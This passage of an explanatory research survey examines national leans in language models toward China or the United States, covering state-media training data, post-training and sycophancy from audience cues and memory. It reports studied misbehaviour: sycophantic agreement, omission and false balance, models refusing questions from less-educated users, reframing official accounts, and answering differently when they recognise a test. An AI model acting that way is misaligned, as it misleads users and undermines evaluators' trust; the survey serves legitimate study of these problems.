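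Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from Chinese chatbots refusing to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction but doesn't repeat the claim, so the 53 per cent figure doesn't measure how often these chatbots spread falsehoods.

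None of these three tests can show that a chatbot favours one country, because every false story they used came from America's rivals or favoured them. A chatbot that rejected every claim from Beijing and accepted every claim from Washington could get a perfect score. A fair test would also include false stories that favour the United States. Even that test would miss propaganda that uses some facts and omits others, as some of the kill-line posts did.

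### How much of this applies to wages and hospitals?

The effect of language is the most consistent finding. Using agreement scores, writing tasks and ratings, Guey and colleagues, Lim and Röttger, and Chang and colleagues all found that models treated China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The NewsGuard audit found a similar pattern for most chatbots. Such different methods are unlikely to all produce the same error.

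Chinese models are also usually more favourable to China than American models are. The evidence that American models favour the United States is weaker. In Chupilkin's experiment, American models penalised Chinese and Russian backing, but so did DeepSeek when it had to give reasons. The American models that Guey and colleagues tested had almost no lean on average. These comparisons are also limited because an audit with one model per company can't separate the effect of a country from the effects of a company's methods.

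Using a model as a judge seems to be a smaller problem than forced choice. In the dual-framing study, GPT-4o mini had to interpret only 7.6 per cent of the answers, and a Chinese model that checked its work agreed on 97.9 per cent of those. Lim and Röttger used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge every text, and that model had the largest penalties for Chinese and Russian backing in Chupilkin's experiment. But labelling the stance of a text is a different task from scoring a policy. When Lim and Röttger compared Gemini's labels with human ones on 500 texts, it scored 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini was about equally accurate in both languages, so it is unlikely to have created the shifts of 17 to 43 points between them.

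The choice of subjects is a more serious limit. Neither the seven topics in the dual-framing study nor Chupilkin's two policies cover wages or healthcare. None of Lim and Röttger's 60 issues is about pay or access to a doctor. The closest are the changing work culture among young people in China and the American responses to inflation and pandemics.

Those three issues give a rough idea of what to expect on living conditions. Lim and Röttger measured how far the stances of Chinese and American models differed on each issue, with zero meaning no difference. The average was 0.056, and the figure for the treatment of Uyghurs was 0.467. Models from the two countries wrote about young people's work culture (0.023) and inflation (0.027) in much the same way. They differed more on the American response to pandemics (0.099), the closest of the three issues to healthcare. For work culture, the language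 of the prompt made more difference (0.061) than the origin of the model.

Models' national leans may therefore be smaller on living conditions than the results for Taiwan or Xinjiang suggest, though three issues are too few to be sure. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing models' answers with official figures for median income or insurance coverage. They could use these figures to work out which lean the evidence justifies and so measure bias itself, which is impossible for most of the political disputes in the audits.

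## Where does a model's lean towards a country come from?

A model can pick up a lean in either pre-training or post-training. If most of the pre-training text about a government is favorable, the model may write about that government favorably too. The examples and ratings used in post-training may also teach it to prefer one side.

The audits in the last section tested finished assistants, so they can't separate these explanations. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects several things at once, including the training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules. To find the cause, researchers have to study one stage at a time.

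### State media in the training text

The main evidence that a model's lean can come from its training text is a set of six studies published in Nature as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control the media also influence language models, because models learn from what the media publish.

The team first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for five-word sequences that also appeared in news articles scripted by the Chinese state or in articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is about 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 per cent.

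Companies rarely publish their training data, and they could have filtered state media out of it. The researchers therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and checked whether they produced the second half. The models did so 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as with phrases from general web text. The models had probably been trained on state media, or on pages that copied it.

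To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pre-training Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta. After as few as 6,400 state-media documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web text, so the content mattered as well as the language.

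Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* gives an example of how retraining changed a model's answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the retrained model called China a democratic country. The researchers interpret the experiment cautiously because text that a model has seen recently affects it more, so the same documents might have much less effect if they were scattered through the whole of pre-training.

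If commercial models have learned from state media in this way, they should praise the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, nine raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government in 75.3 per cent of pairs. On other subjects the result was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese. Audits that used a language model as the judge found the same pattern, including on questions from real users.

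Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less free media, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, but the language made little difference where the media were freest. The team later found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. This is only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, but it fits the Llama experiment well. The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models.

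### Before and after post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the point in training when a lean appears. Some developers release both a *base model*, which has only been through pre-training, and the chat model they made from it. Bladon and Bent compared seven such pairs: four from Chinese companies, two from American companies and one from the French company Mistral.

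Each model received short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. In a version of dual framing, the model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options. Their main results use 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which models usually chose a different country for each question.

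A base model can't hold a proper conversation, but it does assign a probability to every possible next word. Bladon and Bent took the probabilities of the two answers and converted them into log-odds:

Log-odds for China = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, a 46 per cent chance of choosing China. The chat version scored +2.91, a 95 per cent chance, or odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training multiplied the odds of choosing China by about 21.

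The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen ended up with a clear lean towards China. Baichuan's final score is too close to zero to count as a preference, and Yi moved away from China. All three Western models also moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04 points.

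Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region. If a coin toss decided each model's direction, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

Unusually, GLM's base model had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already included some instruction-style data in its training, and they leave GLM out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral. The other six base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15.

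In another experiment, the researchers replaced real countries with invented ones. The chat version of Qwen gave its highest score to "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and its lowest to "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral's model put Bretherland first. An invented country has no history that could justify a preference, so this result measures bias and not just a lean.

The preference may be less visible in ordinary use. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country because it tended to pick whichever came second. The score for Google's Gemma moved further from zero when it wrote out its reasons first, from −1.01 to −4.65.

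All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so the leading commercial assistants may behave differently. The scenarios were all about disputes between states, such as border clashes, spying and trade pressure, and none were about where people live better.

### How both explanations can be right

Waight and colleagues measured what models write about governments, while Bladon and Bent measured which side models choose in a dispute. A model could repeat state media's phrases about the Communist Party without leaning towards either side in a story about a dispute involving an aircraft.

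Base models may also have leans that a forced choice doesn't reveal. They are poor at following instructions, so an even split between A and B may mean only that the model hasn't connected the letters with the story. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04 per cent, so its score means almost nothing. Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on them, so its neutral score is more believable. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes expose a lean that was already there.

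Evidence from domestic politics suggests that pre-training and post-training can together shape a model's lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish the data from each stage. They estimated how far the training text supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, and compared this with the model's positions. The correlation was about 0.91 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. On five of the eight policies, the stance in that stage's data was also stronger than in the pre-training text.

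This pattern suggests that pre-training sets the direction and post-training strengthens it. But eight policies is a small sample, base models give inconsistent answers, and a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the positions. The study also used only English and didn't ask about rival countries.

Bladon and Bent's results for different languages fit a similar account. When they switched from English to Chinese, all seven base models moved towards China, by 0.32 points on average, so at least part of the language effect seems to exist before post-training. The chat models moved towards China by 0.52 points on average, although two moved away from it, and the difference between base and chat models could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style may have affected the answers.

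Training text can't easily explain why Chinese and Western models differ so much in the same language. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, and the others refused less than 3 per cent. Switching to English changed the refusal rates much less than switching to a model from another country. The gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese companies restrict particular subjects, as Chinese rules on AI content require.

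In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found that the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 also differ internally on questions about sensitive Chinese topics, while a similar pair of Llama 2 models does not.

The most likely explanation is that training text accounts for much of the difference between one model's answers in different languages, and post-training for much of the difference between Chinese and Western models. Nobody has yet tested this using a single set of questions and access to every training stage.

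### The rules Qwen3 wrote for itself

A more direct way to look for the effects of post-training is to get a model to write out the rules it follows. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Qwen3, a later Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The project, which studies Chinese media, asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The answer was entirely positive, although a 2025 Pew Research Center survey had found that views of China were improving but still broadly negative.

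The researchers then wrote the first line of Qwen3's reasoning themselves, saying that the model needed to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ending with the start of a numbered list. Each time, Qwen3 completed the list with the same rules: keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rule was to be "neutral and objective".

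The list came from Qwen3, not from a leaked Alibaba document, and Qwen3 may have invented plausible rules because the opening line assumed that rules existed. The contrast between countries is better evidence, because the line was just as leading for Belgium as for China. That contrast suggests that Qwen3 treats China differently, but not that anyone at Alibaba wrote those rules. The China Media Project says it is still testing the method.

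Qwen models are also an exception to the usual language pattern. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that one answered a question about foreign opinion of China more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English. In Bladon and Bent's test, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English (+2.91). If Chinese training text were the only cause, the models should have answered less openly and favoured China more in Chinese than in English.

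Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for patterns of internal activity that were present in Qwen3-8B but missing from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the reverse. By strengthening or weakening one pattern in Qwen3, they could increase or decrease censorship and support for the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening a pattern in Llama made the model assert American superiority. The experiment shows that these patterns affect the models' answers, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced the patterns.

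### From refusing to reframing

Post-training can also change how a lean appears. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can answer questions about images, seven of them Chinese. The questions covered subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and detention in Xinjiang. The researchers recorded separately whether a model refused to answer and whether its answer promoted the Chinese government's account, for instance by calling a detention camp a vocational training centre.

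Four of the models were successive generations of Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Unlike a refusal, a fluent answer about a training centre gives the reader no sign that information is missing. A test that only counted refusals would have rated the newer models as more open.

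Changes in post-training could explain this trend, but the generations also differ in size, and the last one has a new design. The exact percentages are also uncertain because they come from Claude Opus 4.7's labels, and human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account. Both Claude and a second judge, GPT-5.5, missed more than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

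The study also found that both language and the model's origin mattered. Switching from English to Chinese raised the share of answers that promoted the official account from 7.1 to 18.7 per cent in Chinese models, and from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent in the American and French ones. Meta and Mistral have no obvious reason to train their models to defend Beijing, so the rise in their models probably comes from Chinese text. Yang and colleagues warn that the rise in Chinese models could come from Chinese text, post-training or both, since post-training may also differ by language.

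### English text has national narratives too

The flyingpenguin blog post *State Media Control Influences LLMs* argues that the criteria Waight and colleagues apply to Chinese propaganda fit American narratives in English just as well, using popular accounts of George Washington as an example. A personal blog isn't strong evidence about training data, but the objection points to a limit of the Nature studies. Their audits use English answers as the baseline, so if English-language text flatters the United States or is unfair to China, the baseline has the same lean and the audits can't detect it. The audits show that models are more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

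The two bodies of text are still not equivalent. American journalists and officials publish much evidence against their own country, including the count behind the record homelessness figure. Chinese censors can remove similar criticism before anyone collects it for training. State newspapers promoted the American "kill line" while Weibo restricted posts that applied the phrase to China, which left more text about ruined Americans than about ruined Chinese families. A model trained on Chinese web pages from those months could absorb that imbalance even if nobody meant to influence AI.

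Post-training may affect answers about wages and hospitals less than answers about politics. For CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics such as human rights, the models often ignored the country they were asked about and recited official Chinese positions. Across the ten most affected topics, this happened in 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. But the models gave clear answers about education and most economic topics. The exception was Taiwan, which the researcher analysed separately. Even a question about its food could lead a model to say that Taiwan belongs to China.

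The scoring counted only irrelevant material about China, so an answer with none could still contain wrong or one-sided figures. The questions also didn't ask models to compare living standards under rival political systems. A plain question about pay in Poland probably wouldn't prompt a model to recite official positions, but asking whether Chinese socialism looks after workers better than American capitalism might.

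## Does the answer change with who seems to be asking?

An *audience cue* is anything in a conversation that suggests who is asking or what they believe, such as nationality, language, wording or stored memory. Language models respond to these cues, usually more to a user's opinions than to their nationality. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on political questions, disputed history and personal advice, and hardly any covered wages or hospitals.

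### How training rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how sycophancy arises. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of writing task. In human ratings from post-training, they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Developers use such ratings to train a *preference model*, which scores new answers in the raters' place. Both the raters and the preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training an assistant to get higher scores sometimes made it less truthful.

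Even a slight preference for agreement can grow during training, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such ratings.) Suppose that a user makes a false claim, and that a fraction *p* of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it. The preference model turns their choices into a gap between the two scores:

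Score gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by an amount that depends on this gap and on β, which measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores:

Odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

If a model starts out agreeing with the false claim 20 per cent of the time and raters prefer agreement by only 55 to 45, it ends up agreeing about 41 per cent of the time with β at 5, and about 65 per cent with β at 10. If most raters prefer the correction, the same process makes agreement rarer. The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, but real preference models don't score answers this way.

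The effect almost disappears when the model is already confident of the right answer. Obscure statistics are therefore probably more at risk than well-known ones. For example, a user might sway a model more easily on the share of a hospital bill that China's resident insurance pays than on the American median wage.

It is less clear how strongly raters prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. They checked whether each user's claim was valid, so that agreeing with a true claim didn't count as sycophancy. In an Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in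 Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong, the results varied by dataset. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These results narrow Sharma and colleagues' account because they show no general preference for flattery. But they are compatible with it, since training can amplify a small preference. If users are mostly right, a model might also learn that agreement itself earns a high score.

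Developers now often use language models as raters too, with written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write such instructions for 20 desirable qualities. For "social harmony", Opus wrote that the rater should "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised each quality, and others with instructions that emphasised its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test questions and the second on 36.9 per cent. The team had picked qualities likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen ones increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can produce sycophancy, but not how often they do.

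### Flattery without a false figure

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list seven ways in which an answer can be sycophantic, including open agreement and giving in when the user objects. Three of the others are especially relevant to comparing countries because they can mislead the user even when every figure is correct.

*Omission* means leaving out something relevant because it would be uncomfortable to mention. Suppose a user who admires China's system asks about healthcare. The assistant replies that about 95 per cent of people in China have public insurance and that about 100 million Americans have medical debt. Both figures are accurate, but the answer leaves out that Chinese patients pay over a third of the country's health spending out of pocket.

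*Certainty matching* means sounding more or less sure than the evidence warrants because the user sounds sure or doubtful. Nobody has shown that Chinese patients see a doctor faster than Americans do, so an assistant shouldn't firmly agree with a user who is certain of it. An assistant might also become vague with a doubtful user about whether the typical American has a higher income than the typical Chinese person, even though the American's income is higher on every measure in the official data.

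*False balance* means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. An assistant may do this for the sake of people outside the conversation. For instance, it might tell an American that economists disagree about whether the United States or China has the higher typical income, to avoid seeming dismissive of China. It might give all users this same answer, so an audit that only compares answers to different people would miss the false balance.

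### Loaded words and stated politics

The most thorough test of how wording and personal details affect political answers is POLI-SHIFT, a dataset that Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) present in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale between the two sides of the issue. Seven models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and three were closed. The experiment had three treatments:

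- **Wording.** The team asked the same question in the vocabulary of each side, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other.
- **Premises.** A *loaded premise* is a disputed claim that a question takes for granted. One version of a question about immigration might stress pressure on public services, and the other the contribution to economic growth.
- **Biography.** The models received a neutral survey question together with a description of the user. The team used 2,700 descriptions that varied political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

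Across all ten models, changing the wording moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the premise moved them by 1.14. The closed models' averages in this table follow from those totals:

| Result | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from wording | 0.88 points | about 0.4 points |
| Average shift from premises | 1.22 points | about 0.95 points |
| Pairs in which wording reversed the model's side | 16.9% | 4.2% |
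| Gap between answers to liberal and conservative users | 0.83 to 1.48 points | 0.61 and 0.68 points |

The effect of wording varied among the closed models. On multiple-choice questions, it reversed the position of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 20.9 per cent of pairs, but reversed the positions of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in less than 1 per cent. Reversals were less common when models wrote freely. The rate for the open-weight models was 9.8 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent on multiple-choice questions.

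The premise result should be read more cautiously than the wording result. On the multiple-choice questions, models judged separate statements from the two sides, and a model that agreed with both counted as having shifted, even though both can be true. Immigration may strain services and also help growth, for example. In the dual-framing formulas, this shift is *a* + *r*, or twice the habit of agreeing. In most models, premises had a larger effect on free writing, where they were part of the question. But an answer there may discuss a premise without changing its position on the policy.

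The result was clearer with the biographies, where stating an ideology moved answers towards the user's side in every model that gave enough usable answers. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. The team excluded Gemini from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of the biography questions. Gemini also treated users differently by ideology, failing to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones.

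POLI-SHIFT covers mostly domestic politics, such as abortion and gun control. It also includes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, but none of its questions compares living conditions in two countries. The effect of wording ranged from 1.10 points on Gaza to 0.28 on immigration, so nobody can predict its size for questions about wages or hospitals. Wording could easily affect those answers too, though. A user who asks how many Americans live near the "kill line", rather than how many could become homeless, has used one side's vocabulary.

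### Does nationality matter?

Stating a nationality seems to have less effect than stating an opinion. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (*Poli-Bias*, 2026) gave seven open-weight models invented legal cases in which one country had wronged another, for example by bombing civilians. The user claimed to be a law student from either the accused country or the wronged one. The researchers scored each pair of answers +1 if the analysis moved towards the user's country, −1 if it moved away, and 0 if it did neither.

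The models' averages were between 0.03 and 0.12, and only one was statistically distinguishable from zero. The answers often changed, but not consistently in the user's favour. Depending on the model, 12 to 33 per cent of pairs moved towards the user's country and 7 to 23 per cent moved away. Counting every change as sycophancy would therefore have greatly exaggerated it. However, the law students had expressed no opinion about the case, whereas a real user who mentions a nationality may also reveal a view.

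Giving the model itself a nationality also has a limited effect. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Assigning the models a Chinese persona, or asking in Chinese, reduced this tendency only slightly.

A direct order to take China's side has a much stronger effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Russian institute AIRI, tested four models on 109 disputed historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the models read a neutral description and two national viewpoints, then had to choose one viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with one of two added instructions.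 The first asked for an unbiased answer free from stereotypes, and the second told the model, "You are a Chinese patriot", and asked for the Chinese perspective.

These are the percentages of answers that chose the American and the Chinese viewpoint on events involving both countries:

| Model | No added instruction (US / China) | Told to be unbiased (US / China) | Told to be a Chinese patriot (US / China) |
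|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 81 / 19 | 83 / 17 | 5 / 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29 / 24 | 24 / 21 | 0 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31 / 21 | 36 / 17 | 0 / 93 |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71 / 14 | 67 / 14 | 0 / 100 |

Without an added instruction, all four models chose the American viewpoint more often than the Chinese one, although Llama and Qwen often called the two equally correct. The table covers only 14 events, with three answers to each, so small differences between models mean little, but the change under the "patriot" instruction is far too large to be due to chance.

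Salnikov and colleagues told the models which perspective to take, so that change isn't evidence of sycophancy. A user who says "I'm Chinese and proud of my country" hasn't given any such instruction. The experiment shows how easily someone who controls the instructions can get one-sided answers. Asking for an unbiased answer did little, perhaps because the request doesn't identify which of the model's judgements are biased.

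### Language and location

People usually write to an assistant in their own language, so their language is an unintended cue to who they are. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested whether models respond to this cue. Ozerov works for Vals AI, a commercial model evaluator, which benefits commercially when companies want such tests. But the audit is useful because it covers current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

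The audit used hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. As in earlier audits, most models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in other languages, and the differences were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

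These differences alone don't show that a model is adapting to its reader, since it learned each language from different texts. Ozerov therefore also told models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Stating a location doesn't change the language of the question, so a cue about the audience can affect some models on its own. However, this cue describes the company using the model, not what its employees believe.

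Requiring a yes or no answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially. It made models reason much more often about what response the testers expected, and a model that recognises a test may answer ordinary users differently. The free-form answers are therefore better evidence of what users see. Like most audits, this one measures whether answers lean to one side, not whether that lean is a bias.

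Language can also affect which facts a model mentions. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. When asked in Russian about the radio, the models named the Russian inventor Alexander Popov 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time in other languages. The models also nearly always named Guglielmo Marconi, whatever the language.

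Only 4.6 per cent of responses across all the disputes presented one inventor as the only candidate. But someone who asks in English has no way of knowing that a Russian speaker would probably have heard about Popov. Similarly, an answer about living conditions may mention different hardships in Chinese than in English, without either version containing a false statement.

Some older models were less accurate for certain users even on questions with a correct answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Llama 3 and the Claude Opus of that time were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Claude refused almost 11 per cent of questions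 from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions without a biography.

In some refusals, Claude told users that a question seemed to lie outside their experience. It withheld facts from some people that it gave to others. This wasn't sycophancy, because these users had expressed no belief. A migrant worker in Guangdong has at least as much use for accurate wage data as an economist does. The users' biographies exaggerated people's traits, though, and current models may behave differently.

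### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants store information about their users, so a cue from one conversation can affect an answer weeks later. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such information by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a question from that user that invited undeserved agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the question, not just the extra text.

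The profile had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the question, adding only 3.9 points. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately on 34 per cent of questions from users who sounded closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from those who sounded open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it. The invented users had clearer and more consistent opinions than real people do, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary memory.

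Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 people at American colleges chatted with an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models a summary of each person's chats and asked for advice on personal dilemmas. The summaries increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.1.

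The team also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and participants rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The models mirrored people only when they could infer those people's politics from the chats. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. Someone who admires China's system might therefore get a slanted comparison without stating any opinion, if their earlier conversations about American poverty had made their views obvious.

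The way an assistant stores memories can make the problem worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the old conversations, and that extracting notes was a major cause, possibly because a note can lose its context. For example, "The user thinks Americans can't afford doctors" might become "Americans can't afford doctors", which looks like a fact the assistant has already checked.

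*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes this kind of failure in assistants that write their own notes. The assistant accepts a user's claim, saves it, and relies on it in a later chat where it can no longer see the original conversation. Not every later mistake comes from memory, since the follow-up questions in that test led to failures in 35.6 per cent of runs even without a saved note.

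An assistant shouldn't forget everything about a user, because some memories are useful. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. *PersistBench* (2026) focuses on factual questions for which stored beliefs should be irrelevant, and includes users who claim to be experts. An assistant that remembers a user's profession should use it when the user asks about salaries in a rival country, but it shouldn't treat a remembered claim to be an economist as evidence that the user's wage figures are right.

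### Adapting without mirroring

To separate sycophancy from ordinary helpfulness, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count as sycophantic:

1. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image.
2. The answer moves towards it.
3. The move makes the answer less reliable, for example by weakening its facts, its expression of uncertainty, its corrections or its coverage of relevant alternatives.

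Warmth and agreement aren't enough to meet the third condition. A wrong figure isn't necessary either, so the definition covers omission and certainty matching. This is how it applies to the admirer of China's system, the hostile American and the nurse:

| Asker | Cue | Legitimate adaptation | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admirer of China's system | Believes that Chinese people work less than 40 hours a week | Says that employees of Chinese enterprises average 48.6 hours | Praises China's work-life balance and leaves out the hours |
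| Hostile American | Expects to hear about censorship and sweatshops | Discusses both, and says how far Chinese incomes have risen | Describes only abuses |
| Nurse | Wants to know where to work | Adds nurses' pay, shifts and licensing rules | Praises the country she seems to prefer and plays down its long shifts |

A fair assistant may give the admirer and the American different answers because they have different mistakes to correct. Mentioning the 48.6-hour average responds to the admirer's cue but moves the answer away from the admirer's belief, so it fails the second condition. The assistant should also give the American that figure if asked about working hours. It should give the nurse different details while keeping the facts the same for everyone.

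Models seem to represent sycophancy differently from agreement with a user who is right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested models on simple facts and sums that the models could answer correctly, and found separate patterns of activity for agreeing with true claims and with false ones. When they strengthened the pattern for false claims, the models agreed with more false claims, but how often they agreed with true ones barely changed. A developer could therefore, in principle, reduce sycophancy without making an assistant less likely to agree with users who are right.

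The three conditions still leave some cases unclear. In a trial, three people separately applied them to 48 examples. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue. For example, someone who asks "Are ordinary people better off in China?" could be hinting at a belief or just asking a question.

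Li and colleagues also consider the objection that researchers should define sycophancy by factual accuracy, which is easier to measure. Tests based on that definition would be more consistent, but they would pass the answer that praises China's insurance coverage and omits what patients pay. Li and colleagues' own definition also misses some wrong answers, because it requires a cue from the user. For example, it would not count an assistant as sycophantic for wrongly telling everyone that economists disagree about whether Americans earn more.

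## What do developers and governments ask of assistants?

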